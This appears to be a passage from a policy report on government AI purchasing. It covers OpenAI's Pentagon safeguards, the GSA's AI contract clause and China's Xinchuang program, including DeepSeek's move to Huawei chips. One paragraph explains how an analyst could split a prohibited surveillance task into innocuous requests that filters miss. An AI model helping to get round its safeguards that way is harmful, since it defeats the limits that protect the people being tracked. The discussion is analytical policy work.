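OpenAI's main argument for signing is that a developer that works with the military can influence how it uses the developer's models. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud, so requests pass through safeguards that it operates and can update. It also has staff with security clearances working with the government, and it expects to join a Pentagon working group on AI policy. OpenAI argues that other developers reduced their models' guardrails for national security work and relied on usage policies, which are hard to enforce.

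Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, so it had no direct way of knowing whether anyone was breaking its limits. If OpenAI's classifiers work as it describes, they could stop a prohibited request before the model answers. A company that refuses to sell cannot stop such requests, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else.

But a filter can only screen what is sent to the model. At the naval base, an analyst could ask the model to clean up a table of coordinates, then to group the points by device, then to list the devices that stop near a pier. Each request looks like ordinary data work and need not reveal that the devices belong to Americans or that the analyst has 500,000 more to check. A contractual ban applies to the whole project, and the military's lawyers would have to consider it before the first request.

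The cloud-only rule has a similar gap. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, and the DeepMind researcher agreed that current language models are too large and slow to run on a drone. A model in a data center could still choose targets and send them to a drone that runs simpler software. OpenAI would then have to rely on its filters or on the weapons clause.

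A developer's control over its filters also depends on whether it keeps resisting pressure. OpenAI says it won't remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work, but the Pentagon has asked it for fewer refusals, and Google has reportedly agreed to change its filters on request. As Tillipman noted, OpenAI's published text doesn't cover what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use. The Pentagon could then argue that OpenAI wasn't delivering what it had sold. Filters and contractual limits work best together, because the contract gives the company a right to keep its filters, which help it detect breaches.

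Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that the state, rather than the supplier, should control when a model refuses, when it changes version and what it may do. Otherwise, they argue, a supplier can narrow a commander's options through an update or by threatening to withdraw, even if it means no harm. They propose treating models as replaceable parts inside a system that the state owns, with its own checks, logs and human approval. Their argument is conceptual and untested, but it describes well what the Pentagon gains from Google's reported terms. Their proposal also makes the government solely responsible for restraint.

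If companies give up their own limits, the strength of the remaining limits depends on the law. Axios reported that Congress had made little progress on rules for military AI by late April. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, because a person with less than five seconds to review a decision may approve whatever the system recommends.

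## US civilian purchasing and the GSA's AI contract clause

While the Pentagon was negotiating over how its forces could use AI, civilian agencies were getting the same companies' models for about a dollar or less, under government-wide agreements the GSA made with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in August 2025. Seven months later, the GSA proposed a contract clause that would have given agencies far more control over any AI product they bought through its catalogue. It dropped most of its strongest demands before issuing the final text.

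### Models for a dollar

OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to the whole executive branch for a year at $1 per agency (*Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce*, 2025). The GSA's catalogue had previously listed the product at $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Google charged $0.47 per agency for a package of its AI tools, according to the GSA (2025). Anthropic also charged $1, though reports differ on whether that covered an agency or a single user.

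Agencies signed up quickly, placing more than 120 orders by May 2026 and making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to a GSA official in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. The GSA later put its savings from AI agreements at roughly $1.4 billion, or about $400 for each employee with access. The saving is real only if agencies would otherwise have bought the licenses at the usual price, and they almost certainly would not have bought them for 3.5 million people.

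At these prices the government had almost no money to withhold. In the bargaining condition G + S > C, G was about zero and may have been negative, because each developer paid to run its models for federal users. The developers hoped to gain S, which consisted of a government endorsement and a head start with millions of workers whose agencies might pay full price later.

Tillipman, the procurement law scholar, warned in a March 2026 paper that the government's leverage "will not survive renewal", because by then employees have set up projects and habits around one product and the agency has to disrupt their work to leave it. She pointed out that, for this reason, federal purchasing rules already caution against sellers who enter with prices below cost. Laura Stanton, who runs the GSA's purchasing service, argued at a George Mason University webinar that the government lost its leverage through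 scattered purchasing, because it could end up with different terms in different places.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply at different times. Negotiating for all agencies together helps the GSA before those agencies depend on a product. Once they do, a single renewal covers all of them. The GSA can't easily threaten to cut off a tool that a million people use, so its best protection then is having other suppliers to choose from.

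### What replaced the dollar deals

The three offers were due to end on September 30, 2026. OpenAI was the first to replace its deal, with a 27-month agreement that runs until the end of 2028. The new agreement waives the usual license fee of $15 per user per month, halves the price of usage, and requires no minimum purchase. OpenAI is extending the same offer to state, local and tribal governments, which brings the eligible workforce to about 23 million people (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026).

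Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). It then agreed to a 40% discount on usage, also with no minimum, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). The GSA had ended Anthropic's agreement in February on Trump's orders, but Claude was available again by August, probably because a court had blocked those orders in March. The GSA was expanding its business with Anthropic a month after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company.

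Google has kept its promotional deal the longest. The offer expired on November 15, and the company extended it again, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

Agencies may now pay about as much as they would have before the promotion. If an agency's 1,000 employees each use $30 of ChatGPT a month at standard prices, the agency pays $15 per person a month with the discount, or $180,000 a year in total, almost as much as the old licenses cost. An agency whose staff rarely use the tool would pay much less, and one that runs AI agents all day could pay far more. The agreement fixes the size of the discount, so OpenAI can presumably still raise agencies' costs by raising its standard prices.

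Even so, the outcome was better for the government than Tillipman feared. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave large discounts to a customer that already depended on them, and an agency that prefers one can spend nothing with the other. The money is also too small to add much to developers' revenue. OpenAI says it has more than a million users in federal, state and local government. If their employers paid $180 a year for each of a million users, the company would receive $180 million, less than 0.4% of its annualized revenue.

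### Three White House documents

The requirements for how the models should behave came from the White House, in an executive order and two memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs agencies' management and spending.

The first memo, M-25-22 of April 2025, covers how agencies buy AI. It directs them to maximize their use of American-made products, avoid lock-in to one vendor, and stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without permission. A developer therefore has to keep its government customers' data separate from other data and make it easy for those customers to switch vendors. The memo's terms are fairly favorable to vendors. According to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, the memo exempts widely available commercial products and directs agencies to let vendors do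 their own testing where appropriate.

In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that lets agencies buy a language model only if it follows two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be nonpartisan and not to favor "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The vendor must pay to remove the system if an agency ends the contract because the vendor violated these principles and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time.

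The second memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, told agencies how to put the order into contracts. It mainly asks developers for documents, such as a system card, which describes a model and its tests. But it also calls compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment". Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* says this wording could expose a contractor to the False Claims Act. Under that law, a company that knowingly bills the government while breaking an important contract term can owe three times the government's losses.

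Obeying both principles in full is hard. If an education official asks for a summary of research on school suspensions and the model adds a paragraph on how suspension rates differ by race, one reviewer may consider that paragraph part of an accurate answer, and another may call it ideology. The Business Software Alliance found a similar problem in the GSA's attempt to apply the principles. It said a contractor would have to reduce bias in a model's answers, but the neutrality rule seemed to forbid the filters the contractor might use to do so.

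### The March draft

On March 6, 2026, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the GSA published the first draft of its AI contract clause, 552.239-7001. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* linked the draft's timing to the Anthropic dispute, although the draft carried a February date. The GSA planned to add the clause to its catalogue contracts, and vendors would have 60 days to accept it or lose their place in the catalogue, according to Baker Botts.

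GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would give the government a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", a term the Pentagon had already made its standard. It would also prohibit the system from refusing to answer because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". The clause would override any conflicting commercial terms, including a usage policy.

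The ban on refusals did not require a developer to retrain its model or change the model's weights. It would have reached the safeguards that developers can change most quickly, such as separate filters, but not the ones built into the model. For example, if a health agency asked how a toxin would spread through a ventilation system and a filter blocked the question under the developer's biosecurity policy, the developer would have had to let it through, but if the model itself declined because of its training, the developer could apparently have left it alone.

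A contractor and an agency could agree to change the license and the ban on refusals in an individual order, but not the rules on neutrality, testing or American-made AI. This suggests that the GSA cared more about those rules.

### Three versions of the clause

The GSA postponed the clause after industry asked for more time, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. The GSA published a new draft on June 17, held a public listening session in July, took written comments until August 3, and issued the final text in late September. The table shows how the main provisions changed. "Decommissioning" means removing a system that an agency has stopped using. In the last column, "no change reported" means Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, does not mention a change in the final text.

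| Provision | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | Final text, effective October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and work described in the contract | No change reported |
| Refusals based on company policy | Banned, but with no duty to retrain the model | Apparently dropped | No change reported |
| American-made AI | American systems only, with no foreign components | Contractor must "maximize" use of American models free of foreign control | Foreign-control rules remain, with exceptions for open-source AI |
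| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to make the model truthful and nonpartisan | Contractor "must ensure" it; mention of diversity, equity and inclusion removed | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity; ban on ideological judgments removed |
| Training on government data | Banned | Banned | No change reported |
| Open-weight models | No separate rule | No exemption; the developer's duties could reach publishers | Defined separately, without the exception for fully open models |
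| Notice of weakened safeguards | Within seven days | Within seven days | Within seven days |
| Government testing | At any time, using undisclosed benchmarks | Same, but the government must explain an adverse finding | Right to test remains |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Liability for decommissioning | No cap | Only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem; official sets the cap | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

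Some of the changes were unfavorable to contractors. The June draft's neutrality requirement was stricter than the March draft's because it required contractors to guarantee a result rather than make an effort. The final text gives the government more freedom over suspension than either draft did.

### Which demands the GSA dropped

After the first round of comments, the GSA dropped the two terms that would have most weakened developers' usage policies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June license covers only the work described in the contract and the features the vendor sells commercially. If a developer's filters are part of the commercial product, an agency would have a weak case for demanding a version without filters. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license.

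The ban on refusals seems to have disappeared at the same time. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that a term about safety guardrails is among those missing from the June text. Trade groups barely mentioned refusals in the long comments they filed over the summer, and they are unlikely to have ignored a ban that was still there. The ban is also very unlikely to have returned in the final text, since groups that had criticized the drafts reacted with relief.

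The GSA also replaced its requirement to use only American AI. The March wording barred any AI component that a foreign entity had made, developed or controlled. Companies could hardly have complied, because American AI products routinely contain open-source code written worldwide. The June draft allowed incidental foreign components if they created no security risk or foreign control.

Nvidia had the clearest success on open models. The June draft sorted suppliers by role and required the main contractor to pass a set of duties on to each, including the model's developer. But a company that publishes an open-weight model may have no contract with the user and may never see government data. Nvidia argued that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final text roughly adopts this approach, passing duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data.

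Palantir had the opposite complaint. As an integrator, it did not want to answer for models that other companies had built. It urged the GSA to withdraw the clause, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The GSA went ahead anyway. The main contractor is still responsible for applying the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its suppliers, a stricter standard than the "due diligence" in the June draft.

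The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that no existing model can always be truthful, so a flat requirement of truthfulness would make contractors liable for a known weakness of the technology. It asked for a promise of reasonable efforts and a standard cap on liability. The Business Software Alliance also wanted the reasonable-efforts promise. Both groups got most of what they wanted on this point. A contractor can now owe at most $500,000 for decommissioning on a $2 million order, whereas the March draft set no limit.

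The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaign for civil liberties online, objected along with companies. They and two other groups criticized the neutrality rules. Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" when the GSA removed most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026). The final text also protects records that would reveal how the government works, using a definition very close to one Tillipman proposed at the listening session.

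### What the government kept

The GSA kept its ban on training with government data, even though the Business Software Alliance wanted an exception for improving products. The ban probably requires little change from the large developers. OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' data in ChatGPT Enterprise, so the ban mostly makes an existing commercial practice a federal requirement.

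The GSA also kept the right to run its own automated tests, which may cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses. The Business Software Alliance had asked for recognized public benchmarks instead, because a company can't design a product to pass a test it hasn't seen. The GSA has a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since developers could train a model to do well on a published test without improving its behavior elsewhere.

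The greater risk is that officials will use a vague standard against answers they dislike. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording left less opportunity for political abuse, but thought an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. The broader right to suspend a model makes such pressure easier. In the example about school suspensions, an agency could turn the model off without deciding whether the extra paragraph was biased.

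A developer might respond by making its model more cautious on political subjects for every customer, since maintaining a separate version for the government is expensive. Government purchasing would then have changed the model's safety behavior, but outsiders would struggle to detect the change.

The clause also kept the foreign-control rules for models whose developers publish the weights but not the training data and code. If the developer publishes all three, the model counts as "fully open" and the main contractor does not have to pass the rules on for it. Most well-known open models, including the leading Chinese ones, are released with only their weights, so they do not qualify. The Business Software Alliance had wanted the GSA to allow foreign open-weight models as long as the contractor met security requirements. The clause does not ban Chinese models outright, as some governments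 have, but it gives contractors a reason to avoid them.

The June draft would also have required developers to give their US government customers 30 days' notice before changing a model to comply with a foreign law or policy, such as a European regulation. The Business Software Alliance wanted the GSA to remove a related duty to disclose such changes, because global companies build one product to satisfy many countries' laws.

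### Seven days to report weaker safeguards

One provision in all three texts encourages safety more directly. A contractor must tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially increases bias, weakens a model's guardrails or behavioral constraints, or makes its answers worse. The June version called for the contractor to describe the change, its purpose, how the company evaluated it and any new risks.

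In March this requirement appeared alongside the ban on refusals, so the GSA was asking developers to remove some safeguards for agencies and to report when they weakened others. These demands were largely compatible, because the government wanted to decide for itself which limits applied and so needed to know when a developer had changed them.

The duty only requires notice and does not stop the developer from making the change. Agencies often buy through a contractor other than the developer, and the seven-day notice period begins only when the contractor identifies the problem. If a developer loosens a filter on June 1 and the contractor notices on June 22, the agency may not hear until June 29. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that contractors often don't learn of such changes unless the developer publishes release notes.

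Still, the notice requirement could have a modest effect. A developer has a reason to keep better records of its changes if it knows that its customers must report weaker safeguards. An agency that receives a report can retest the model or suspend its use. No public evidence yet shows that an agency has done either under the clause, which has been in effect for less than two months.

### Why the GSA retreated

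The changes look like bargaining. The GSA opened with demands that few vendors could accept, then moved toward the positions of those who objected in detail. In the bargaining condition, the cost of complying (C) would have been very high, because a developer might have had to build a separate product for the government, while G was tiny for developers charging a dollar. S was also far smaller than in the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic, because a vendor that refused would have lost its place in the catalogue but not its private customers.

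That calculation is different for contractors that earn most of their income from federal work, because losing access to the GSA's contracts could ruin them. This may explain why integrators and trade groups did much of the arguing over the clause. Frontier developers had less at stake and seem to have been less prominent in the debate. OpenAI had accepted "GSA's AI terms and conditions" in its new agreement by September 10, before the final clause came out.

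Commenters can't be credited with every change, because some of the March demands went further than White House policy. The April 2025 memo asked agencies to maximize their use of American AI, not to exclude other AI, and the June draft went back to "maximize." Trump's order gave vendors time to fix a problem before they had to pay for decommissioning, while the March draft did not. In both cases the GSA may have been correcting its own drafting.

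The GSA also had legal reasons to be careful. Federal law favors ordinary commercial terms for commercial products, and Palantir argued that the agency had no authority to make a government-wide rule. A defense law for 2026 limits which terms the Pentagon can pass on to commercial subcontractors once the Pentagon publishes a list of permitted terms. The Business Software Alliance warned that a supplier could face two conflicting sets of rules because the Pentagon also orders through the GSA's contracts. Three Republican senators, Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd, wrote to the GSA on June 11 to object that the clause made contractors liable for suppliers that might have no relationship with the government. Their letter came too late to have much influence on the June draft, but it may have affected the final one.

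The GSA's own goals also limited how strict the clause could be. It wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly and buy it through the GSA catalogue, but companies warned that they might sell to the government by other routes. A clause that drove away suppliers would have undermined the agreements the GSA was celebrating.

It is still unclear why the GSA dropped the any-lawful-purpose license and the ban on refusals. The administration had not abandoned the principle, since that same spring the Pentagon was signing classified agreements that allowed any lawful use. Civilian agencies may have had little need for these terms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, had already resolved its problem with Claude's refusals by working with Anthropic. GSA lawyers may also have wanted to avoid the Anthropic dispute after the March court order. Industry pressure is still the most likely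 main cause, since contractors had objected and the GSA said it was responding to their comments. But the evidence of its influence is stronger for the changes on liability and open models, where the new text closely follows specific requests.

### A temporary rule

The GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulation for a category of contracts without first changing it. Officials could use the clause immediately and may add it to existing contracts. It became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and the GSA planned to add it to its catalogue contracts on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

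The clause applies when the government buys a language model or a product in which one is an important feature. It does not apply to tools that contractors use only internally, such as a chatbot that helps a consultant draft a report. Where it applies, it still overrides conflicting terms of service.

A deviation lasts until the GSA withdraws it or turns it into a permanent regulation. The agency has promised formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, but has not said when. It could use that process to bring back demands it dropped in 2026. By then more agencies may depend on these models, which would make it harder for the GSA to exclude a supplier that refused those demands. But the government would also be paying for what it uses, so a developer that refused would lose more revenue than when the price was a dollar.

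## China's Xinchuang program and its extension to AI

China began steering its public buyers away from foreign technology long before the GSA's clause gave American contractors reasons to avoid foreign AI. Its Xinchuang program (short for "information technology application innovation" in Chinese) started with office computers and software and expanded to AI chips in late 2025. It does not yet seem to cover AI models, so it affects developers mainly through the hardware their models have to run on.

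### From government offices to state enterprises

Chinese officials feared that American intelligence agencies could spy through American products, especially after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. They also feared that Washington could cut off supplies, as it did to the telecommunications company ZTE in 2018. The Financial Times reported in December 2019 that the Communist Party's Central Office had ordered government offices and public institutions to replace 30% of their foreign computers and software in 2020, 50% in 2021 and the last 20% in 2022. Before the program turned to AI, it focused on replacing Intel and AMD processors and Oracle databases, according to Tom's Hardware.

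The program then extended to state-owned companies. *China Intensifies Push to ‘Delete America’ From Its Technology* (Lin, 2024) reported that a 2022 instruction called Document 79 requires those in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027. Senior officials and executives could read the order but not copy it. The companies must also report their progress every quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *China wants to rid itself of Western tech by 2027*.

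The 2027 deadline is hard to confirm. The public version of Document 79, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is about "value creation" in state enterprises and does not mention removing foreign software. So the evidence for the deadline comes from people who described the order to Lin. Still, several state enterprises have adopted Huawei's accounting and supply-chain system in place of products like those of Oracle and SAP, according to China Daily's *Huawei's ERP system gains traction with SOEs, rivaling Oracle and SAP* (2025).

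### How a product gets approved

A supplier submits a product, such as an operating system, to two state-backed evaluation centers, one for information security and one for the protection of state secrets. The centers publish a list of the products they consider "secure and reliable". A separate purchasing standard determines which buyers must require a product that has passed the evaluation. Those buyers include this requirement in their tenders, and each bidder promises in writing to meet it.

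China's finance and industry ministries (2023) issued the standard for operating systems in December 2023, alongside standards for databases, computers and servers. Party and government bodies at township level and above, and the public institutions that directly support them, must require a "secure and reliable" operating system. Other buyers may omit this requirement.

That exception probably explains why the public sector can still buy some foreign products. A 2026 price list on Shanghai's government purchasing platform includes a desktop computer with an Intel processor and Windows 11 for 5,220 yuan. A public hospital might be able to buy this computer, though a ministry would have trouble doing so.

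The standard's technical requirements also suit Chinese suppliers. An operating system must work with several families of processor, including Chinese designs, and support Chinese encryption methods. Its maker must store any data it collects in mainland China and be able to provide the source code for outside review. During bidding, the buyer must accept the supplier's promise of compliance and can't demand a test report, but anyone can check the published list.

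### The 20% price preference

China has also given domestic goods a price advantage in government procurement since January 1, 2026. Under the notice from the State Council's General Office (2025), when domestic and other products compete, the buyer deducts 20% from the domestic bid before comparing prices. The government still pays the full bid price.

Suppose a city office wants a server and receives two bids.

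| | Domestic server | Imported server |
|---|---|---|
| Price quoted | 1,200,000 yuan | 1,000,000 yuan |
| Price used in the comparison | 960,000 yuan | 1,000,000 yuan |
| Price paid if it wins | 1,200,000 yuan | 1,000,000 yuan |

The domestic server wins on price even though it costs 200,000 yuan more. A domestic bid can be up to 25% more expensive than an imported one before it loses this advantage, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Shanghai's finance and industry authorities (2026) let a small company add its small-company discount to the 20%. If that discount is 10%, the buyer multiplies the company's bid by 0.7, so the bid can be almost 43% more expensive than an imported one.

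Price is often only part of a bidder's score. Suppose price counts for 30 points out of 100, with the cheapest bid getting all 30 and the others scoring in proportion. The deduction would raise the domestic server's price score from 25 to 30 and lower the imported server's from 30 to 28.8. The imported server could still win if it had a better warranty.

For this preference, "domestic" means made in China, regardless of who owns the company. The notice gives foreign-owned companies equal treatment and forbids buyers to specify a brand. Goods from China's bonded zones (special customs areas) also qualify under the finance and industry ministries' implementing opinion (2025). An American company's server assembled in Suzhou could get the 20% deduction, but a Party office might still be unable to buy it because its processor had not passed the security test.

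The definition of a domestic product will become stricter. The finance ministry has five years to set the minimum share of a product's component costs that must come from China, and each requirement will have a transition period of three to five years. Until then, manufacturing or assembling the product in China is enough. In one bid to a public buyer in Guangxi, the supplier declared that Huawei switches for an AI network were of domestic origin and left the component share blank, as the rules currently allow.

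An AI developer selling only a model probably doesn't benefit from the preference, which covers goods but not intangible assets. China's government accounting standards classify software as an intangible asset unless it is an essential part of the hardware. When a bid combines several products, domestic goods must make up at least 80% of the total cost, and Shanghai's formula includes services in that total. Under that formula, a bid with 7 million yuan of domestic servers and 3 million yuan of work to adapt and install a model gets no deduction, because goods are only 70% of the cost. A supplier that delivers the model already installed on a server could plausibly count much more of the cost as goods.

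### AI chips

Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (November 2025) reported that the Chinese government had told new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would consider projects further along case by case. The report relied on two unnamed sources, and the government does not appear to have published the guidance.

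The policy could affect a large market. According to TechInformed's summary, Reuters reviewed government tenders and found that AI data-center projects had received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. That money also paid for buildings, power and other equipment, so the figure overstates how much the state spent on chips. But the guidance applies to any project with state funding, so a small public investment could determine which chips a mostly private data center buys.

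AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon joined a Xinchuang procurement list in December 2025. The separate "secure and reliable" testing program published its first results for AI chips on May 26, 2026. It approved nine chips from seven companies: Huawei, Alibaba, Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads, according to MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026).

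Li (2026) noted in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* that the May list did not include two well-known chip companies, Cambricon and Kunlunxin. Their absence may not mean that their chips failed. A source told the South China Morning Post that companies can choose whether to submit their chips.

### Appliances and models

Hardware companies also sell appliances, which are servers with domestic AI chips and a model already installed. They became popular during the rush to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025. A city office can run one without engineers who know how to make a particular model work on a particular chip.

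When a government buys an appliance that runs an open-weight model, the appliance's maker gets the sale and the model's developer may get nothing. If a city spends 2 million yuan on an appliance with a DeepSeek model, the purchase creates demand for domestic chips but may add nothing to DeepSeek's G in the bargaining condition G + S > C.

The lists of "secure and reliable" products don't yet seem to include any language models, but officials have publicly asked developers to support the program's goals. On May 22, 2026, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, said it was guiding developers to do more to adapt domestic models to domestic chips, according to a weekly bulletin from China's research center for industrial control security (2026). The statement did not make this a condition of any purchase.

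The measures differ in how far they bind anyone.

| Measure | Who it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Secure and reliable" operating systems | Party and government bodies, and institutions that support them | Published, binding rule |
| 20% price preference | Government buyers comparing domestic and other goods | Published, binding rule |
| Replacing foreign software by 2027 | State enterprises in finance, energy and other sectors | Reported order, absent from the public text |
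| Domestic AI chips only | New data centers with state funding | Reported guidance, apparently enforced |
| List of approved AI chips | Chip companies and their customers | Published test results, binding only where a purchasing rule requires them |
| Adapting models to domestic chips | AI developers | Public guidance |

Local governments also offer incentives. The Shanghai government (2025) encouraged companies in the city to use secure, domestically developed software and offered subsidies of up to 80% of the contract price for eligible software projects. Private companies can decline, but they may forgo a large subsidy if they do.

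### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

The clearest change by a developer is DeepSeek's work to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei said the two companies had cooperated closely and its whole line of large Ascend systems was "fully adapted" to the model, the South China Morning Post reported. Huawei supplies the chips, and its claim covers inference, which means running a finished model. Leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training.

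Other chip companies also supported V4 quickly. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that Cambricon had its own version working on the day of release, which previously only Nvidia had managed. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence adapted a smaller version, V4-Flash, to more than eight chip designs. Cambricon and the academy did this work themselves, so it is better evidence of demand for DeepSeek's models than of a change in DeepSeek's priorities.

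DeepSeek's later work is stronger evidence. In October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for customers, which supports both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On December 1 it published the version it uses on Huawei's Ascend chips and said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling heavy traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

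DeepSeek also gave figures from two hours of operation, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, or pieces of words. The median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, after which the model produced about 138 tokens a second. The wait was short partly because the system had already stored the results of processing most of the input.

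Each Huawei Ascend chip brought in 118 yuan (about $17) an hour in revenue at off-peak prices, according to Lian (2026) in the China Securities Journal. DeepSeek did not say what share of its traffic runs on Ascend, but it is clearly using the chips to serve paying customers as well as to demonstrate a model for officials.

DeepInfer also supports Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia chips, so DeepSeek has not given up American hardware to satisfy the state. DeepSeek's engineering priorities have changed, but there is no sign that this affected the model's safety behavior. Moving a model from one chip to another does not change what it will refuse to do.

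### State buying and other explanations

American export controls gave Chinese developers a strong reason to adapt even if the state bought nothing, because a developer that can't count on getting Nvidia's best chips needs an alternative. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) describes V4 this way, saying tighter controls had accelerated China's effort to supply its own chips and software. Hangzhou has an obvious interest in this account because it is DeepSeek's home city, but the account is plausible.

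DeepSeek also needed more computing capacity. According to Fortune (2026), it warned in April that V4 could handle only limited traffic until the second half of the year. It expected to cut the price of the larger V4-Pro as Huawei produced more Ascend 950 chips. A company selling access to a popular model would want those chips regardless of what government offices were buying.

The approved list is a weaker explanation, because Huawei's two entries in May were the Ascend 310 and 910, while DeepSeek's December figures come from the newer 950. If DeepSeek mainly wanted to qualify for government work, the listed chips would have been the more obvious ones to feature. However, DeepSeek's software may also help with those chips, since chips in the same family have much in common.

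Informal direction could also have played a part. The planning agency's statement came a month after V4, so it can't have caused that release, but officials may have given the same advice privately much earlier. In late May the state's semiconductor investment fund was reportedly leading DeepSeek's first funding round, at a valuation of $45 billion before the new money, according to the same research center's bulletin a week later. The fund invests in Chinese chip companies, so it would benefit if DeepSeek made their products more useful, though its influence would come from ownership rather than procurement.

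State buying probably matters most through data centers. If a city helps pay for a data center that contains only domestic chips, any developer that wants to use it needs a model that runs on those chips. Access to that capacity is part of S in the bargaining condition, and it can matter even to a developer that has never sold anything to the city. DeepSeek has also reduced C, the cost of complying, for its competitors by publishing code they would otherwise have to write.

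The chip restrictions also create demand for Chinese chips that doesn't depend on American export controls. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that American controls spurred Chinese investment in chips. But it notes that Beijing banned foreign chips in state-funded data centers shortly after the United States began to relax its export controls. If Washington allowed more sales, private companies could go back to Nvidia, while new state-funded data centers would still have to buy Chinese chips. Purchasing policy would then influence developers more than it does when American chips are scarce.

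Export controls and chip supply are the best-supported explanations for DeepSeek's work, and state buying probably made that work more worthwhile. The evidence that procurement changed chip companies' behavior is stronger, because the government buys their products and tests them directly.

### What localization costs

Public buyers may pay more for worse products. The price preference lets them accept a domestic product that costs up to a quarter more than an imported one. A data center that must remove installed Nvidia chips also loses time, and may lose money if it can't resell them. The restriction hinders training most, because Chinese developers still rely on American chips for it.

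Developers and chip companies have to spend engineers' time on compatibility. Most software for running large models was built around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend* (Chu, 2026) describes adapting this software to Ascend as slow and poorly rewarded work. With several approved chip companies, engineers may have to repeat parts of that work for each one, which leaves them less time to make models better or safer. DeepSeek's published code should reduce the work for Huawei's chips, but much less for the others.

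Local protectionism can make the duplication worse. A city that has invested in a chip company may prefer that company's chips to better ones from another province. The State Council's notice forbids buyers from discriminating by ownership or by where a brand is registered, and *China targets unified, open national market* (Ren, 2025) presents it as a step toward a single market with equal treatment for all companies. But city and county finance departments do much of the enforcement, and they belong to the local governments that may want to protect their own companies.

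## DeepSeek in Chinese local governments and state enterprises

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and Chinese local governments began installing it within weeks. The central government had not publicly ordered them to. Because R1 is open-weight, local governments could run it on their own servers without signing a contract with DeepSeek, and most of the money they spent seems to have gone to hardware companies.

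### The first deployments

Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, was running R1 on its government network by early February and opened it to every department. According to Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025), the district had already launched 34 AI applications on Chinese models since 2024. Some departments in Guangzhou adopted DeepSeek at about the same time as Longgang. Suzhou put R1 and an older model, V3, on a public computing platform where users could adapt V3 with their own data.

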